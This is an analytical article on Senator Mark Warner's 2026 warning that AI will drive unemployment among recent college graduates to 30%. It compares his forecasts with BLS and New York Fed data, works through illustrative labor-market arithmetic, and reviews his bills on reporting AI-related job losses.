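# Senator Warner's "Hair on Fire" Warning about AI and Jobs

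## What Senator Warner said on 16 April 2026

On 16 April 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a business conference in Washington that he was "literally, hair on fire" about the job losses he expects from artificial intelligence. He predicted that unemployment among recent college graduates would reach 30% within two years. He said most chief executives were publicly playing down the losses they described to him in private. He also called the hacking ability of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic was holding back from general release, a "holy heck moment". Semafor reported the remarks the same morning in *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026).

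Warner fears "dislocation", by which he means workers losing jobs, or never getting them, faster than new work appears. He does not expect AI to permanently reduce the amount of work in the country, and he told the conference that he was an "AI optimist" in the long run.

The unemployment rate, the figure Warner cites most often, is the share of people working or actively looking for work who have no job. It excludes graduates who stop looking or go back to school until the job market improves, and it counts a graduate serving coffee as employed. The market for graduates can therefore get a good deal worse before the rate changes much. The definition of "recent college graduates" also varies by source, covering people aged 20 to 24, 22 to 25 or 22 to 27.

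### A technology investor in the Senate

Warner invested in telecommunications before he went into politics, so he is not a natural opponent of the AI industry. Munis (2026) identifies him in *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* as the founder and former managing director of the venture capital firm Columbia Capital. He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in 2008. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Mark R. Warner*, lists him on the Finance, Banking, Budget and Rules committees.

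Warner's best-known post is vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies. The minority party fills that seat. In *Data centers, AI, and what comes next*, he says he has been chair or vice chair for nearly a decade. That experience gives him some standing on the hacking question but no special view of the labor market, where he relies on what employers tell him and on public statistics.

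He also represents the state with the most data centers. These are buildings full of computers, and those that train and run AI models need large amounts of electricity. In July he introduced a package of AI bills that included federal minimum standards for data centers. Belmore (2026), in *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers, worker displacement*, placed Virginia's communities and institutions at the center of much of the debate. Many of his constituents therefore know AI both as software and as large buildings near their homes that use local electricity and water.

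In April Warner was seven months from an election. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his campaign. In March he had said on the Big Technology Podcast that helping to steer AI policy was probably his main reason for running again (*Senator Mark Warner*, 2026). A candidate who campaigns on a problem has some reason to make it sound large, though Warner had been making similar forecasts since at least the previous November. He won on 3 November 2026 with 60.12% of the vote to Republican Bert Mizusawa's 39.62%, according to an unofficial count (Potomac Local News, *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa*, 2026). He has said this fourth term will be his last (Pope, *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*, 2026).

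Warner was speaking at a conference of chief executives when he said that chief executives were holding back in public. The news company Semafor holds the conference, Semafor World Economy, in Washington every year. *Semafor says over 200 CEOs have already committed to attend* (Bauder, 2025) described the plan for a gathering of global chief executives modelled on Davos. The 2026 edition ran from 13 to 17 April, in the week of the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and had more than 500 speakers. *More than 500 global CEOs, policymakers and cabinet secretaries gather* (Banjo, 2026) described a mood of "deep unease" over a shaky ceasefire with Iran, with tariffs, inflation and AI adding to it. Semafor's programme lists Warner in a series called "Powering the Future", interviewed by Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of the magazine The Argument.

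### The interview

Warner said his view had changed in stages. He was first "interested", then "concerned", then "think it's a big thing", then "oh my gosh". Finally, he said his hair was on fire because he "cannot believe what I think is going to be dislocation". He did not date the stages. The list is weak evidence about the labor market, since it records one man's mood, but it is more interesting as a sign of how fast an informed and friendly observer was revising his views.

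In the conversation, which C-SPAN also carried, Warner divided the problems with AI into data centers, security and jobs, and he thought data centers were by far the easiest. That is understandable, since the dispute there is over who pays for power and water and what neighbors are told beforehand, and legislators have written rules about such things for a century. He treated security as urgent because of Mythos. His "hair on fire" warning was about jobs.

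Warner expects AI to have done a great deal of good in six to eight years, but the next two to four years frighten him. These views are consistent if jobs disappear before new industries arrive. He made this point to the Senate in July, when he said that workers whose skills are no longer wanted do not feel the productivity gains immediately. The timing would be especially bad for 22-year-olds, because the losses would come when a first job matters most. But his argument does not establish how long the gap between the job losses and the new industries would last, and his own estimate of it has varied.

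Warner admitted that nobody had shown him a solution. He had made a similar complaint in February, when he said that industry leaders he pressed on what people should train for "don't really know either" (Egitto, 2026, *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI*). At the conference he offered one idea, paying first-year business students to switch to nursing or other health care, and said he raised it mainly to provoke a response.

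The politics worries Warner nearly as much as the economics. In the scenario he fears, young people follow their parents' and teachers' advice, get a degree, and find no job. They are angry, and so are the parents who paid for the degree. Populists on the left and right, who agree on little else, then join forces to shut the technology down. Warner would consider that a disaster because the medical and scientific benefits would be lost too. On this view, helping displaced graduates is partly a way to prevent a voter backlash against AI.

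This seems to conflict with something else he said on the same stage. Explaining why he opposes a pause in building data centers, he said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, since the tools were already out in the world. If so, it is unclear why he should fear people who want to try, but his February remarks suggest an answer. He told Egitto that a backlash could make Americans "walk away from it" and lose their lead over China, which would not back off. On this view, one country could still give up AI even though the world as a whole could not. That position is coherent, but it makes the backlash argument depend heavily on the race with China, and a reader who cares less about that race will find it weaker.

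Warner also explained why he expects AI to affect jobs differently from Virginia's earlier losses. The state lost its textile jobs as production moved abroad, and that loss fell on mill workers. In March, he had argued at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of Washington officials and Silicon Valley executives, that AI differs from globalization because it will reach white-collar jobs. If he is right, the standard advice to the next generation after a mill closed, to get an education, would now steer them toward the jobs at risk. A few years ago that advice narrowed to learning to code, which Warner told the forum had been well meant but "completely the wrong answer", in remarks that Munis reported.

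Another difference makes his warning harder to judge. When a mill closes, everybody can see the job losses because they are concentrated in one town. A firm that hires six trainees instead of its usual twelve leaves hardly any trace, so the damage could be larger than it looks or much smaller than Warner fears.

Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026) contrasted Warner's alarm with the views of another conference participant, the head of Scale AI, who expected no employment "apocalypse" and said that many companies were only using AI as an excuse for layoffs.

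### How AI reaches office work

The systems Warner has in mind are large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The resulting models can draft a memo, summarize a contract or write working software. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and Mythos was one of them in April 2026.

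An AI agent is a language model with a goal and some tools. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running code, looks at the result, and picks the next step, continuing until it finishes or gets stuck. A user can therefore give it a whole task, whereas a plain chatbot only answers a question and stops.

Such systems can take on office work without a robot because so much of it already consists of words, figures and code passing through a computer. One example is customer service at the American telephone company Verizon. CXM (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dan Schulman, said in June 2026 that AI handles forgotten passwords, billing queries and ordinary account changes, while a person and an agent work through the harder cases together.

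The newest people in a profession usually do its routine work. Junior analysts collect figures, for example, and junior programmers fix small bugs. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Asterisk of Optimism* (2026), an account of a talk Warner gave in March, notes that AI is best at these entry-level tasks and raises the concern that a profession that stops hiring beginners will later run short of experienced people. In his July speech, Warner listed business, finance, marketing, software development and customer support as vulnerable fields, where entry-level jobs have long been "the first rung on the career ladder".

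This explains why the fear is about graduates in particular, but it does not show that they are losing out. A firm may use an agent to do a beginner's tasks and let the beginner go, or it may keep the beginner and expect more work from them, and the choice does not depend on the technology alone.

### What was new in April

Little of what Warner said was new, apart from his remarks on Mythos. Jobs had not always been his main concern, however. When he chaired the Intelligence Committee, he said in a conversation written up by Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy that "public markets and public elections" were probably the areas that scared him most. By November 2025 he was warning about jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that he had told Bloomberg unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% in two to three years.

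Warner had already made most of his April argument on 23 February 2026, at the opening of a cybersecurity company's office in Arlington. He said that AI would bring large benefits over a decade but disruption before then, that the industry had no answers, and that populists might "shut down that innovation". He also wanted AI companies to help design and pay for a program to move students and recent graduates into other careers.

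In March he repeated the warning to several audiences, in stronger language. He told an education conference that he was an "AI optimist with a big asterisk" and imagined parents asking why they had spent $200,000 on a degree. He told the newsletter writer Alex Kantrowitz, in Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, "I want to be more optimistic. But I ..." and conceded that his own bills on the subject were "small incremental steps". On 24 March he told the Hill and Valley Forum that he now expected a far bigger and quicker transition than he had five months earlier, roughly when he had been talking about 25%. The next day he attacked a data center moratorium, as Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) reported. In April he repeated his opposition and half apologized for the word "idiocy".

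Warner's figures did not rise as his language grew stronger. In March he had offered to bet on 30 or 35% within two years, and at the education conference he spoke of 33 to 35% within two and a half. His April figure of 30% is at the bottom of that range. He did shorten the period of danger, from the next "two to five to seven years" in February to three to five in March and two to four in April. "Hair on fire" looks more like a stronger way of putting a view he already held than a response to new evidence about jobs.

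On 21 July, Sen. Mark Warner widened his time frame again, telling the Senate that the disruption over the next five years would be "beyond jaw-dropping". *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), published by his office, gives the speech in full. He introduced six bills that day and compared the moment to the rise of social media, when Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines". He also repeated a complaint he had made on the Big Technology Podcast in March, that the country had no good data on the subject. He told the Senate that "we don't know nearly enough" about what is actually happening to American workers.

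## The forecast of 30% unemployment among recent graduates

Warner has given a numerical forecast of unemployment among recent graduates at least five times since November 2025. He bases it mainly on private conversations with employers and has published no model, so nobody can check how he reached it. Readers will be able to compare the forecast with actual unemployment, but they will first have to decide which unemployment rate he meant, because he hasn't made that clear in public.

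### Five versions of the number

The earliest and mildest version of the forecast appeared in *AI Risks Leaving 25% of New College Grads Jobless, Senator Says* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2025), which reported on 18 November that Warner expected AI to drive unemployment among recent graduates to "as much as 25%" within two to three years. "As much as" sets a ceiling, so almost any lower rate would be consistent with the forecast. The later versions, including the flat 30% that Semafor reported in April, dropped the qualifier.

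| When he said it | Rate | Period he gave | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | up to 25% | two to three years | November 2027 to November 2028 |
| 24 March 2026 | 30 or 35% | two years | March 2028 |
| March 2026, to an education conference | 33 to 35% | two and a half years | about September 2028 |
| 16 April 2026 | 30% | two years | April 2028 |
| June 2026 | 30% | by 2028 | end of 2028 at the latest |

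The date in the last row is partly a guess. Dogwood's *Sen. Mark Warner*, a short item on a Virginia news site, reports that Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI that the rate could reach 30% by 2038. The committee held such a hearing on 11 June, according to its *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). The next day, a Chinese video caption, Sina's *美参议员警告AI将致毕业生失业率飙至30%* (2026), gave his figures as about 9% now and 30% in 2028. A video caption is poor evidence, but everything else he has said on the subject fits 2028 rather than 2038, so 2038 is probably a slip, either his or the site's.

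The April version is the one to hold him to, because it is definite and he made it on the record to a large audience. The government publishes each month's unemployment figures early in the following month, so the April 2028 figure should appear in early May 2028.

### Where "about 9%" comes from

The caption gives a starting point of about 9%, while Munis set the March forecast beside a rate of 5.6%. Both numbers are genuine but come from different series.

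The 9% matches a series from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. The rate was 9.3% in August 2025, the latest month available when Warner made his first forecast. It was 9.7% in September, up from 6.8% a year earlier, according to the trade news site HR Dive.

The 5.6% matches a Federal Reserve Bank of New York series on unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Munis wrote before the March 2026 figure existed and so was quoting an earlier reading, but the bank later put March at 5.6% too. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* carries the series back to 1990. Its rate for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.3%, in the same summer that the BLS rate passed 9%.

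Journalists have mixed the two up. *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption* (Fore, 2025) attributed the 9.3% to "the Federal Reserve". The mistake is easy to make because the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the BLS series in its online database, FRED.

Age explains much of the gap. Few people hold a bachelor's degree at 20 or 21, so the BLS group consists mostly of the last three graduating classes, while the New York Fed's group includes about six. Unemployment is highest just after graduation, when nearly everyone needs a new job at once. Macromostly's *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* points out that even in 2018–19 and 2022–23, excellent years for American workers, 22-year-olds with a degree had a higher unemployment rate than 22-year-olds without one. The graduates had just left college, while the others had been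 working for a while, so the difference doesn't mean that the degree had hurt them.

Unemployment is much lower among slightly older graduates. HR Dive put the rate at 3.6% for degree holders aged 25 to 34 when it was 9.7% for those aged 20 to 24. The rate is also low when all graduates under 29 are counted together. It averaged 3.7% from 2022 to 2025 in research covered by The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*.

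The time of year also affects these figures. The New York Fed seasonally adjusts and smooths its series, but the BLS series for graduates aged 20 to 24 is raw. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment rates for graduates aged 22 to 25 are nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months. Warner's 9% is therefore a late-summer number. When he spoke in April 2026, the latest reading in FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026) was 4.3%, for March, less than half his figure. At the time of the June hearing, the latest was 5.8%, for May. The June figure, published a few weeks later, was 8.9%, so "about 9%" was out of date when he used it but accurate again once that figure came out.

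Both series come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, which includes fewer people from smaller groups. The BLS rate for graduates aged 20 to 24 fell from 7.3% in February 2026 to 4.3% in March. Such a large change in one month is probably due more to who was in the sample than to a surge in hiring. The rates for narrower groups in FRED vary even more. For male graduates aged 20 to 24, the rate was 13.0% in August 2025, 11.0% in September and 9.0% in November. For people of the same age with an advanced degree, a very small group, it was 1.9% in May 2015, 18.4% in June and 0.3% in September.

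This makes the bet harder to settle than it sounds. The rate for a small subgroup could reach 30% in one unusual month without meaning much, so an average over at least three months would be a fairer test. The April deadline also works against Warner, because the raw rate is low at that time of year. If "within two years" means any month before the deadline, his best chance is the summer of 2027.

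### The latest figures

Neither series has started to rise toward 30%. The BLS rate for graduates aged 20 to 24 was 8.9% in June 2026, 8.1% in July and 7.8% in August, according to FRED. The August figure was 1.5 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Fairlie and Wu compared those three months with the four previous summers, using graduates who had left education and had no higher degree, and found no spike. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees.

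The New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025 and again in the first quarter of 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported it. It fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, its lowest in more than a year, according to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026). A steady climb from 5.6% in March 2026 to 30% two years later would have put the rate at about 11% by August. Warner did not predict a steady climb, and a sharp rise in 2027 would still prove him right, but so far the rate has fallen slightly.

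Unemployment among recent graduates has risen since March 2019, when the New York Fed's rate was 3.6%. Georgetown CEW, a Georgetown University research center, noted a jump from 4.6% in March 2024 to 5.8% in March 2025. Most of the recent deterioration had therefore happened a year before Warner's speech, and the rate has changed little since. In spring 2026, KCLU's radio story *How young people are navigating a tough and rapidly changing job market* (2026) called 5.6% a post-pandemic high, but the station added a correction because the rate had been slightly higher in several months of 2025.

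Recent graduates have also lost ground relative to the workforce as a whole. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) notes that their unemployment rate was typically below the national rate in the 1990s and early 2000s. Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, found the two rates nearly identical as recently as 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, the rate for recent graduates was 5.2%, while the national rate was 4.2% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026). Unemployment was much lower among all people aged 25 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, at 2.5% in September and 2.9% in October, according to FRED.

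Unemployment among recent graduates peaked at 20% in June 2020, during the pandemic, and at 13% after the previous recession, according to Fortune (2020), which used Labor Department data. Warner's 30% is one and a half times the pandemic peak, which came when much of the economy had shut down. Many of the jobs lost that spring came back when businesses reopened, but AI, the cause in Warner's forecast, would not go away by itself.

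Underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that do not normally require a degree, rose slightly while unemployment fell. The New York Fed put it at 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 42.5% in the third. It had also been 42.5% at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020. The rise is roughly consistent with graduates taking other jobs instead of waiting when they cannot find professional work, though a one-point change is too small to prove it. The New York Fed cautions that these jobs are not necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them as a step to something better.

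### Illustration 1: how slow would hiring have to become?

Simple arithmetic shows what a rate of 30% would require. The numbers here are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose that every month a share *s* of people with jobs lose them, and a share *f* of unemployed people leave unemployment. The unemployment rate *u* stops moving when the two flows are equal, that is, when *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*. Rearranging gives the steady state:

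*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

A value for *f* comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025), which followed people aged 22 to 27 from month to month in the Current Population Survey. Over the year to June 2025, 37.1% of unemployed graduates left unemployment each month, either because they found work or because they gave up looking.

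Putting *f* = 37.1% and the New York Fed's *u* = 5.6% into the formula gives *s* of about 2.2% a month. This is close to the 1.9% that Cline and Kaymak got by measuring the flow into unemployment directly. The table holds *s* at 2.2% while *f* falls.

| Share leaving unemployment each month | Average time unemployed | Steady unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1% (year to June 2025) | 2.7 months | 5.6% |
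| 18.6% (half) | 5.4 months | 10.6% |
| 12.4% (a third) | 8.1 months | 15.1% |
| 5.1% | 19.5 months | 30% |

Halving the exit rate would be very bad for job seekers, but it would raise unemployment only about a fifth of the way to Warner's 30%. Reaching 30% would require an exit rate near 5%, at which the average unemployed graduate would be out of work for more than a year and a half.

Cline and Kaymak found that young graduates' exit rate from unemployment averaged 47.0% between 1976 and 2000. It has fallen by about ten percentage points since then, and the Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025) treats this decline as the main reason for their high unemployment. For a drop in hiring alone to produce the unemployment Warner forecasts, the exit rate would have to fall another 32 points in two years.

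Layoffs could account for part of the increase. If the exit rate stayed the same, job losses would have to rise from 2.2% to about 16% of young graduates' jobs every month. If the exit rate halved, they would still have to reach about 8%, between three and four times the present level. Unemployment would also take time to reach its new level. If the exit rate had dropped to 5.1% overnight in April 2026 and the job-loss rate had not changed, unemployment would be about 26% two years later and still rising.

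A serious objection to using this formula against Warner is that it leaves out new entrants. It treats young graduates as a fixed group who move between work and unemployment, but a new class arrives every summer, and many of its members are looking for work without ever having lost a job. A firm that stops taking trainees harms those people, so the formula understates how quickly a hiring freeze could raise the unemployment rate among the youngest graduates.

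### Illustration 2: two bad graduating classes

A second calculation assumes that AI harms only new entrants, the classes of 2026 and 2027, which will leave college between Warner's April speech and his deadline. It also assumes that all classes are the same size and that everyone in them is working or looking for work.

The New York Fed defines recent graduates as those aged 22 to 27, which covers six graduating classes. If the classes are equal in size and the four older ones stay at 5.2% unemployment, the two newest would each need about 80% unemployment to bring the overall rate to 30% ((6 × 30 − 4 × 5.2) / 2 = 79.6).

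That is close to impossible, because four in five new graduates would have to be looking for work and failing to find any, even in bars, shops and warehouses. Those who stopped looking would no longer count as unemployed. Even if the unemployment rate for older classes doubled to 10.4%, the rate for the two new classes would still have to reach about 69%.

The answer is different for the BLS age range of 20 to 24, which includes only about three graduating classes. If unemployment in the oldest class stayed at 9%, it would have to reach about 40% in each of the two newer classes for the average to be 30%. People two years out of college normally have a rate below 9%, and if theirs were 5%, the newer classes would need 42.5%. These rates are still extraordinary, at twice the pandemic peak, but a severe hiring freeze in office work could conceivably produce them.

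If Warner meant the end of 2028, as he seems to have done in June, the required rate is lower because a third new class will have graduated by then. All three classes in the BLS group would be new, and each would need an unemployment rate of 30% for the group to reach 30%. In the New York Fed's group, three of the six classes would be new, and each would need a rate of about 55%.

### How much depends on the definition

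Warner's forecast could therefore look right on one measure and badly wrong on another, even in the same job market. If unemployment were 40% in each of the classes of 2026 and 2027 and didn't change for anyone older, the BLS rate would rise to about 30%, but the New York Fed's rate would rise to only about 17%.

His starting point of 9% suggests that he means the BLS series, which is probably the fair one to use in judging the forecast. On that series, the rate would have to rise a little more than threefold from 9% to reach 30%. It would have to rise more than fivefold from the 5.6% that Munis cited alongside his March bet.

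Broader definitions of unemployment support Warner's forecast somewhat. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu added these "sidelined unemployed" and found that this raised the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 by nearly two percentage points. If more graduates gave up looking, the gap could widen, and the official rate would then understate the damage Warner fears. At its present size, the gap makes little difference to a forecast of 30%.

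If Warner meant that 30% of recent graduates would be underemployed, lacking a job that normally requires their degree, his forecast had come true before he made it, since the New York Fed's figure was already above 40%. The graduate he worries about, with a costly degree and no career, may well be working behind a bar and so count as employed. But he said unemployment, and both official unemployment series remain far below 30%.

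## What chief executives say in private, and the bills to make employers report

When his interviewer asked how he had arrived at 30%, Warner named no one but described what executives had told him in private. A telecom company expected to replace 41,000 customer service agents with a couple of hundred. A law firm had hired no first-year associates. Other employers were hiring a half or a third as many beginners as before, and an investor was preparing to value software holdings at zero in the accounts.

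He had told similar stories to Big Technology in March. One law firm, perhaps the same one, was going to "take a pause" before hiring any first-year associates. A midsized firm had cut its back office from 23 people to three, and some "big brand name firms" were halving their internships or dropping them. He thinks executives say less in public because they worry the news would "freak people out", according to Semafor.

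### What the stories are worth

Private reports like these deserve some weight because the partners of a law firm, for example, know the size of next autumn's intake long before it appears in any statistic. Ben Smith, the founder of Semafor, similarly told the Associated Press at the conference that many companies seemed to have stopped or slowed hiring. One chief executive had told him that when somebody leaves, the company asks the manager to see whether AI can fill the job. Smith added that it was still too early for clear numbers, according to Rev's transcript, *Semafor World Economy Forum 2026* (2026).

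An executive with a dramatic plan for AI has more reason to talk to a senator known to worry about it than one whose hiring is much the same as last year. Warner could therefore hear many alarming accounts even if only one employer in twenty were behaving this way. Because he gives no names, his listeners can't tell whether the law firms he mentioned in March and April are the same one, and nobody will be able to check in 2028 what happened to the 41,000 agents.

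Some of the stories are also about plans. The telecom company expects to replace its agents, and the investor is preparing to write down the holdings. A law firm that pauses hiring can resume the next year. The back office has already shrunk, but only by 20 jobs.

The telecom story is the most striking, but it has little to do with graduates. Going from 41,000 agents to 200 would be a cut of 99.5%. The research firm Forrester predicted a much smaller cut, with AI halving the number of customer service jobs by 2030, according to HR Dive. Phone companies are also moving some of this work back to the United States. *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027* (Keith, 2026) reports one such plan, and Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer* (2026) describes a chief executive who expects to automate much of his customer service and bring some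 jobs back. These plans suggest that companies had moved many of the jobs abroad, so some of Warner's 41,000 agents may be abroad too. Replacing those agents would not directly raise American unemployment. Most of the agents in the United States don't need a degree for the job, so recent graduates would mainly lose a fallback option.

The law firm's missing associates would have law degrees, and the series that matches Warner's 9% excludes anyone with an advanced degree, so that rate would barely move even if every law firm in the country stopped hiring first-year associates. The investor's story is even less relevant to the forecast because it concerns the price of software companies, not how many people they employ.

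The smaller intakes do bear on the 30%. If 9 people in a class of 100 new graduates are unemployed, and the New York Fed's underemployment rate of 42.5% applies to the other 91, about 52 have jobs that need a degree. If every employer halved its intake for those jobs, and the 26 graduates who missed out took no other work, 35 of the 100 would be unemployed. Two classes like that and an older one at 9% would average about 26% unemployment, or about 32% if employers cut their intakes to a third of their original size.

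Warner's 30% falls between those results, so his forecast could be derived from his anecdotes, although he has never said he did it this way. The calculation works only if the firms he hears from are typical of all employers and graduates turned down by employers such as banks refuse jobs such as waiting tables. If firms that halved their intakes accounted for only a fifth of degree-level hiring, unemployment in a new graduating class would rise from 9% to about 14%.

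### What finance chiefs expect and what companies announce

Public statements by executives can't settle whether Warner's stories are typical. Semafor reported that the head of the job site Indeed told the same conference he did not expect unemployment to become uncontrollable, since there were "so many open positions" in fields like construction and plumbing. That may be his honest opinion, but if Warner is right, an executive who privately expected the worst would say something similar.

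A survey is a better test, because the researchers choose whom to ask and usually promise to keep the answers confidential. Munis compared Warner's March remarks with a survey of chief financial officers, which implied a loss of 0.4% of jobs in 2026, or about 502,000 out of 125 million. Finance chiefs generally have a say in how many people their company employs, and fear of alarming the public should not have affected their answers much. If most executives were privately planning cuts on the scale of Warner's stories, I would expect a much higher total. Munis does not say how many officers answered or how the researchers scaled the answers up to the whole economy, so I trust the rough size of the figure more than its exact value.

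A small share of all jobs can still be a large share of first jobs. American colleges award roughly two million bachelor's degrees a year, so if all 502,000 of those jobs would have gone to new graduates, a quarter of a graduating class would miss out on one. The losses are very unlikely to be that concentrated, and Warner's examples include call center agents and back-office staff. But the survey doesn't rule out a few bad years for people starting work, and it covers only 2026, while his forecast runs to April 2028.

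From May 2023 through October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers ordinarily lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month.

Comparing the two figures gives Warner his best support. The finance chiefs expected to lose 2.4 times as many jobs in one year as companies had publicly blamed on AI in three and a half years. Executives seem to expect more job losses than they announce. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because a firm can shrink without layoffs or announcements by not replacing people who leave. Some of the expected cuts may also never happen. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect if Warner were right that executives are holding back but wrong, so far, about how much.

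### AI as an excuse

Jason Droege, the chief executive of Scale AI, made nearly the opposite accusation at the conference, that many companies were only using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Scale AI supplies data for training AI models, so Droege has an interest in calming people down. But Munis reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made the same complaint in February, calling the practice "AI-washing". If they are right, Goldman's figure of 208,000 is too high, because it includes people who would have lost their jobs anyway after their employers hired too many staff or sold too little.

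Both accusations are plausible because executives have reasons to understate or overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that is replacing people with AI may keep quiet to avoid frightening the staff it still needs or drawing attention from senators. A company that is cutting jobs for more ordinary reasons may prefer to credit AI, because adopting AI sounds like a strategy and hiring too many people sounds like a mistake. The same company might well give investors one explanation and its staff another.

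AI developers have mixed motives too. Forecasting mass job losses advertises how capable their products are, but it also invites regulation. Warner told the Hill and Valley Forum that Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI "evangelists" were "literally consciously pulling back on their predictions". Amodei has become less specific. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, and by January 2026 he was writing of "unusually painful" disruption. That change fits Warner's account, but Amodei may also have become less sure of the number.

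Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered another explanation on the conference stage. He said Amodei was thinking about where the technology would be in three to five years. Clark, who runs a team of economists, said that so far he could see only "potential weakness in early graduate employment in some industries."

Verizon shows how little an outsider can tell about AI's role in layoffs. Its chief executive, Dan Schulman, has said publicly that AI agents are replacing some of the company's customer service staff, and that satisfaction with them is 12.8 percentage points higher than with the previous service, according to HR Dive. He also expects AI to replace 20% to 30% of the American workforce within two to five years, according to PhoneArena's *Verizon warns of pain as corporate strategy takes a dark turn*. But he insists that AI had nothing to do with the 13,000 layoffs he made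 after taking over. PhoneArena called the timing "hard to ignore".

If Schulman is telling the truth, he passed up the excuse that Droege says many companies use. If he isn't, he is hiding AI's role at his own company while predicting enormous losses everywhere else, an unusual version of what Warner describes. If Schulman had attributed the layoffs to AI, a count based on companies' own explanations would have included 13,000 more, or about 6% of Goldman's total.

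### Three bills and a letter

Warner has responded to this confusion by asking for better data. He announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in November 2025. They led a letter from nine senators to the federal statistical agencies on 6 March 2026. Five days later Warner introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and on 30 April the Workforce Transparency Act with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican.

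| Measure | Who would report | What they would report | How often | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Major companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs and other job effects | Quarterly | Mandatory |
| Letter to the agencies | Employers and households, through federal surveys | Hiring, layoffs and work tasks affected by AI | Depends on the survey | None; a request to the agencies |
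| Commission Act | A commission of legislators and experts | Expected job changes, then proposals for laws | Twice, 7 and 13 months after enactment | None on employers |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | Anonymous totals on how people use AI | No fixed schedule; the Labor Department would report yearly | None |

Only the Clarity Act would require private employers to report on jobs. The Labor Department would compile their answers and publish a report, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. The announcement mentions no penalty for companies that fail to report. A more basic problem is that the bill relies on executives whose public statements Warner distrusts. If they play down job losses because they fear the reaction, they have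 the same reason to do so in figures meant for publication.

The Workforce Transparency Act is much gentler, and it is a surprising bill for Warner to have introduced two weeks after saying his hair was on fire. It finds that AI's most immediate effects are occurring "at the task, skill, and workflow level", rather than through the loss of whole occupations. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let an AI company send the Labor Department figures on how much people use its systems for writing, coding or analysis, broken down by place and age range. The list of data does not include hiring or layoffs. The figures would have to be at least 91 days old. The bill also excludes AI systems that a company designs mainly for its own internal use, so a bank that built its own agent would have nothing to submit for it.

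The bill also forbids federal agencies from treating a company worse for choosing not to take part. The Labor Department could go to court only to stop a participant from knowingly misrepresenting its data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. The bill doesn't require these companies to do anything, so supporting it is easy, but their records would still be useful because nobody else can see what their customers do with AI.

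A less noticeable clause, which may be more useful, would set up a working group to find ways of publishing labor data that combine age with occupation, to show what is happening to entry-level workers. With such figures, researchers could see whether companies were employing fewer 23-year-old programmers, and no one would have to explain why.

In their letter, the senators ask for similar reporting. The monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey collects figures from employers on how many people they hired and how many left, but does not break them down by occupation. The senators want it to, and they also want employers to report how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. The full letter, published in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026) by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, also proposes adding AI questions to the monthly household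 survey and a new group of young people to a long-running study of Americans' lives. The senators could not order any of this, and the statement they cited, which accompanied the 2026 spending law, only "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on jobs.

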